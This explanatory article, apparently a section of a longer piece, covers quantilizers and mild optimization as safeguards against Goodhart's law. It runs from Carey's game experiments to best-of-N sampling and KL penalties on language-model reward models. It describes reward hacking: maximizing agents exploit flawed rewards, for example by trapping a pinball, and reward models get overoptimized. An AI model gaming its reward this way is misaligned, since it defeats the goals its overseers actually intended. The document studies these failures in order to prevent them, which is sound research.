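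The experiments tested the simple version on a small grid. One false tile appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile and had an average true reward of at most 0.03. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With one good tile, they got between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on δ, which is less than the 0.45 they would have averaged by choosing evenly between the good tile and the false one. Results varied widely between runs.

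### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three modified computer games with human demonstrations.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Explicit reward (U) | True performance (V) | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
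| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car episodes by playing the game himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper episodes in about four hours. The two people's Hopper totals add up to 3,735, so one of the published figures is wrong. The pinball games came from an existing public dataset.

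The maximizers were reinforcement-learning agents trained on U. The imitator was a neural network trained to predict the players' moves from all the recorded episodes. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole episodes by U, kept the top fraction q, and trained the same kind of network on only those. The reported results are for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the methods description gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5.

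The quantilizers had a higher V than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizers but not of the imitator.

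Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilizing, because it is the only one of the three games in which I is never positive, and so the only one with a theoretical guarantee. Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The quantilizer has only a sample of episodes from D, and the trained network only approximates the behavior in the episodes that the quantilizer keeps. Both problems get worse as q falls. With q = 0.01, the network learns from about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and only 4 in Video Pinball.

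The Video Pinball quantilizers apparently didn't learn to play like the best-scoring people. Their explicit reward, U, showed no clear trend as q fell, whereas in Mountain Car and Hopper it rose, as it should. The pinball experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the guarantee is useful when an agent actually quantilizes.

The agent succeeded in Hopper because leaning forward was correlated with good performance in the human episodes, so the episodes with the most lean were better examples to imitate. It also departed from the theory, because it could make movements that no demonstrator could have made, and Taylor's bound doesn't cover those. People could only push each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all, while the network applied the average of its predicted pushes.

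*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) later tested a close relative of quantilizing, without any learning. The program drew N random options, each with a true value and an independent error, and kept the one with the highest sum. This "best-of-N" method makes no option more than N times as likely as it would be in a single random draw, so the same limit applies as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. N ranged from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. When the errors followed a normal distribution, the true value of the chosen option rose steadily with N. When they followed a Lévy distribution, in which enormous errors are fairly common, the true value never rose significantly above zero, the average for a random option. A Lévy distribution has an infinite mean, so no finite k describes the average hidden loss, and the bound of k/q gives no protection at any q.

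## How does the result bear on Goodhart's law and mild optimization today?

### The form of Goodhart's law that quantilizing addresses

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and quantilizing mainly helps with the extremal kind. *Embedded Agency* lists four kinds, following a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the highest-scoring action owes part of its score to luck, so it is usually less good than it looks. In the causal form, the score is correlated with the goal, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room. In the adversarial form, other people learn what the measure is and exploit it, as teachers might when they know how a school will use their test scores. In the extremal form, the score tracks the goal over ordinary actions, but the optimizer chooses actions so far from ordinary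 that the score no longer tracks the goal.

Quantilizers address the extremal form of Goodhart's law because they rarely take actions that are very rare under D, so they mostly take actions for which designers have evidence that U and V agree. This limits the damage from a bad U without repairing U. If U leaves out market crashes, the trades that cause them may still score highest, and a quantilizer may then make those trades more often than human traders do. Quantilizing also does little about the other forms. Shrinking every score toward the average can correct for luck, but if all the scores shrink in the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, and for a given q so does the quantilizer's behavior. If the teachers all exploit the test, k has no known value.

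### Other ways to optimize mildly

A satisficer may meet its threshold by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do, but that advantage comes entirely from the base distribution D. If D describes programmers who give most jobs to the strongest optimizer they have, a quantilizer will probably do the same.

One might object that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a very short output. Suppose a program draws 1,024 actions from D and a maximizer chooses which one to take. Its choice contains log2(1,024) = 10 bits of information and makes no action more than 1,024 times as likely as under D. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has the same limit, and in general a q-quantilizer corresponds to a maximizer with log2(1/q) bits of output. So if ten bits from a powerful maximizer are dangerous, the quantilizer seems no safer.

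How dangerous the output is depends on D, not just on the number of bits. If one of the 1,024 possible messages launches a missile, ten bits are enough to launch it. If all 1,024 messages represent plans that people might well have made, the worst the maximizer can do is pick the worst of those plans.

Jeremy Gillen argues that some assumptions about the error favor cutting off the very top of the distribution as well as the bottom. Under Taylor's assumption, the hidden loss can fall on any action, so there is no reason to avoid the highest scores in particular. But suppose the designer of the ten-action example knows that only the action scoring 10 can have a hidden loss. With k = 0.5, that loss could be as large as 5. The agent should then take the action that scores 9, which guarantees 9. The best quantilizer, with q = 0.3, is guaranteed only 7.33. A designer might reason this way when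 an extreme score is itself a sign of error, as with a trading plan that is projected to double the owner's money every day.

### Best-of-N sampling

Much of the recent evidence on how hard to optimize comes from language models. The language model serves as D, since it gives every possible answer a probability. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its score serves as U. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

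Best-of-10 has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer, so neither makes any answer more than 10 times as common, but the quantilizer gets more out of that limit. Its pick is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top tenth, so on average it is at the 95th percentile. For best-of-N, the chance that all N draws fall below a fraction u of the distribution is u^N. The winner's position therefore has density N × u^(N−1), and its average is

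∫ u × N × u^(N−1) du = N/(N + 1), with u running from 0 to 1.

For N = 10, the best draw is on average at 10/11, or about the 91st percentile. About 35% of the time (0.9^10), none of the ten draws is in the top tenth.

A program could come closer to a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. No answer would become more than 10 times as common, and the average pick would be at almost the 95th percentile, but the program would have to generate ten times as many answers as best-of-10 does.

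### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers also train language models to score higher, and they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version they started from. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. If P(a) is the trained model's probability of giving answer a, it is

KL = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a)/D(a)],

in units called nats. Because this is an average, a small total can conceal an enormous change in a rare answer. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer one time in a trillion, and training raises this to 1%, while every other answer becomes 1% less common. Then

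KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−12) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats.

The answer is now 10 billion times as common. By this measure, best-of-10 moves more than six times as far from the base model, even though it makes no answer more than 10 times as common.

| Change to the base model | Largest increase in any answer's frequency | Average percentile of the pick | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
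| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 times | 95 | 2.30 nats |
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 91 | 1.40 nats |
| Move 1% onto a one-in-a-trillion answer with the top score | 10^10 times | 50.5 | 0.22 nats |

If the reward model overrates that rare answer by 1,000 points, the third change raises the expected score by about 10. If it overrates the answer by a million points, the change raises the expected score by about 10,000 for the same penalty. In 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart* generalized this result. When very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models that the paper measured looked light-tailed, but the paper warned that future ones might not be.

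*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, argues more broadly that a constraint's guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. If a single rare answer could be disastrous, the quantity that matters is the largest increase in any answer's probability, which q and N control, while a KL penalty controls an average.

### How far to depart from the base model

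Carey's choice of q becomes, for best-of-N, a choice of N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the result depends on it. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers (the square root of the average squared error), and let C measure how rare good answers are under the base model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at most about

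C/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues also proved that the loss does grow like ε√N in some cases, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

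Taylor's limit grows with N itself, not with its square root. The difference comes from measuring the error by its square, and a quantilizer benefits in the same way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[|I|] = E_D[(Q/D) × |I|] ≤ √E_D[(Q/D)²] × √E_D[I²] ≤ ε/√q.

At q = 0.01 the multiplier is 10 instead of 100. But ε is at least as large as the average absolute error, and can be much larger if a few errors are huge. A designer who knows both figures should use whichever gives the lower limit.

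Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative to best-of-N, the agent that Appel derived from a limit on squared error. This agent favors answers in proportion to how far their score exceeds a threshold. A parameter β sets how cautious it is, and no answer becomes more than roughly 1/β times as common. With β = 0.05, that factor is about 20, while a KL penalty of the same strength can allow a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. The best β is proportional to the reward model's error, ε, so halving ε doubles the factor that the agent should allow. Drawing more answers then takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

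In the experiments, a small language model answered grade-school math questions, with 8,192 draws per question. Under the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. Under the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. These figures use the best β for each case. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but caution clearly helped when the reward model was poor and made little difference when it was good.

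Another approach is to correct the score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score. They drew up to 512 answers per question and compared three ways of choosing:

| Method | Math: best accuracy at any N | Math: accuracy at N = 512 | Hard reasoning: best accuracy at any N | Hard reasoning: accuracy at N = 512 |
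|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the correction | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Correction alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On the hard reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. Similarly, in Carey's analysis, an agent should stay with imitation when the errors in U are large compared with the possible gain in U.

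Reward models don't always fail like this. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one of those six reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three others, choosing by score reduced accuracy from the start, and the loss was between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

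Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a limit on N and the other half to test it. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit gained 9.2 points on average in the six bad cases and 0.85 points over all 65. Setting the limit this way requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Watching the score isn't enough, since *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that true quality may start to fall while the score is still rising.

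In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to do without marked answers. Their method adjusts its level of caution to the distribution of the top scores for each question, and is more cautious when many of them are close to the maximum. On math, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, it did better than methods with a fixed level of caution. But Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted trouble less accurately than chance, although they could not test the full method on their data.

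The amount of training data also matters. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how large a KL divergence a reward model can support if it was trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their theory, rewards follow a normal distribution, and the KL divergence should grow like the logarithm of M. Optimizing beyond that point brings no gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, no method can gain more than about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, or 5.2 with 300,000.

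To test this, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgments. The highest true reward that best-of-N reached rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. The fit explained 97–99% of the variation with noiseless judgments and about 95–96% with noisy ones.

A q-quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), so the theory suggests lowering q as the amount of data grows, with 1/q growing no faster than M. But the theory describes average performance when rewards are normally distributed and leaves out rare disasters, so it can't replace an estimate of k.

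### Is the limit worth its cost?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, concludes that limiting optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. Its first author, Rohin Shah, was hopeful in 2019 about quantilizing over whole plans. The two views are compatible, since a safeguard can work and still reduce performance too much to be worth using. DeepMind favors measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, such as better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards.

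The results on language models partly support DeepMind. In most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested, high scores were a reasonable guide up to N = 32, so a tight limit would probably have reduced accuracy without any benefit. Where the reward model was poor, a limit improved the answers. In the math test by Yu and colleagues, stopping at the best N would have raised accuracy by almost eight points compared with N = 512. But a wrong answer to a math question is a small loss. None of these experiments included the rare, very large losses that quantilizers are meant to guard against, so they provide little evidence about the benefit that DeepMind weighed against the drawbacks.

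*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that some principled limit is necessary because nobody can predict when optimization will start to do harm or when a system will become too capable to control. It proposes stopping training early or restricting the model's size, which would limit what the system learns rather than how it chooses among actions.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a middle course, which it calls Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, but a sufficiently constrained one can improve on the status quo. However, the proof shows only that a suitable objective exists. The constraint is also a KL penalty, which doesn't limit how many times more likely a rare action can become.

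Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, name quantilizers as one possible way forward. In one of their models, researchers compare an agent's values with human values, all between 0 and 1, on a sample of possible states of the world. The researchers accept the agent if the two differ by more than α with a probability below β. However small α and β are, some values pass this test and still lead a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues construct an example by copying the human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. They don't show that training is likely to produce such values. They also prove nothing about quantilizers, but suggest that such systems could be easier to control or redirect.

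Taylor's limit shows what a quantilizer would add in that model. Suppose that D is the distribution on which the researchers tested the agent. The quantilizer then reaches a state where the values differ by more than α with a probability below β/q. It loses at most 1 there, and at most α anywhere else, so

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − α − β/q.

With α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected true value is at most 0.02 below its expected score. The same test gives no protection against a maximizer, because a maximizer picks the spike.
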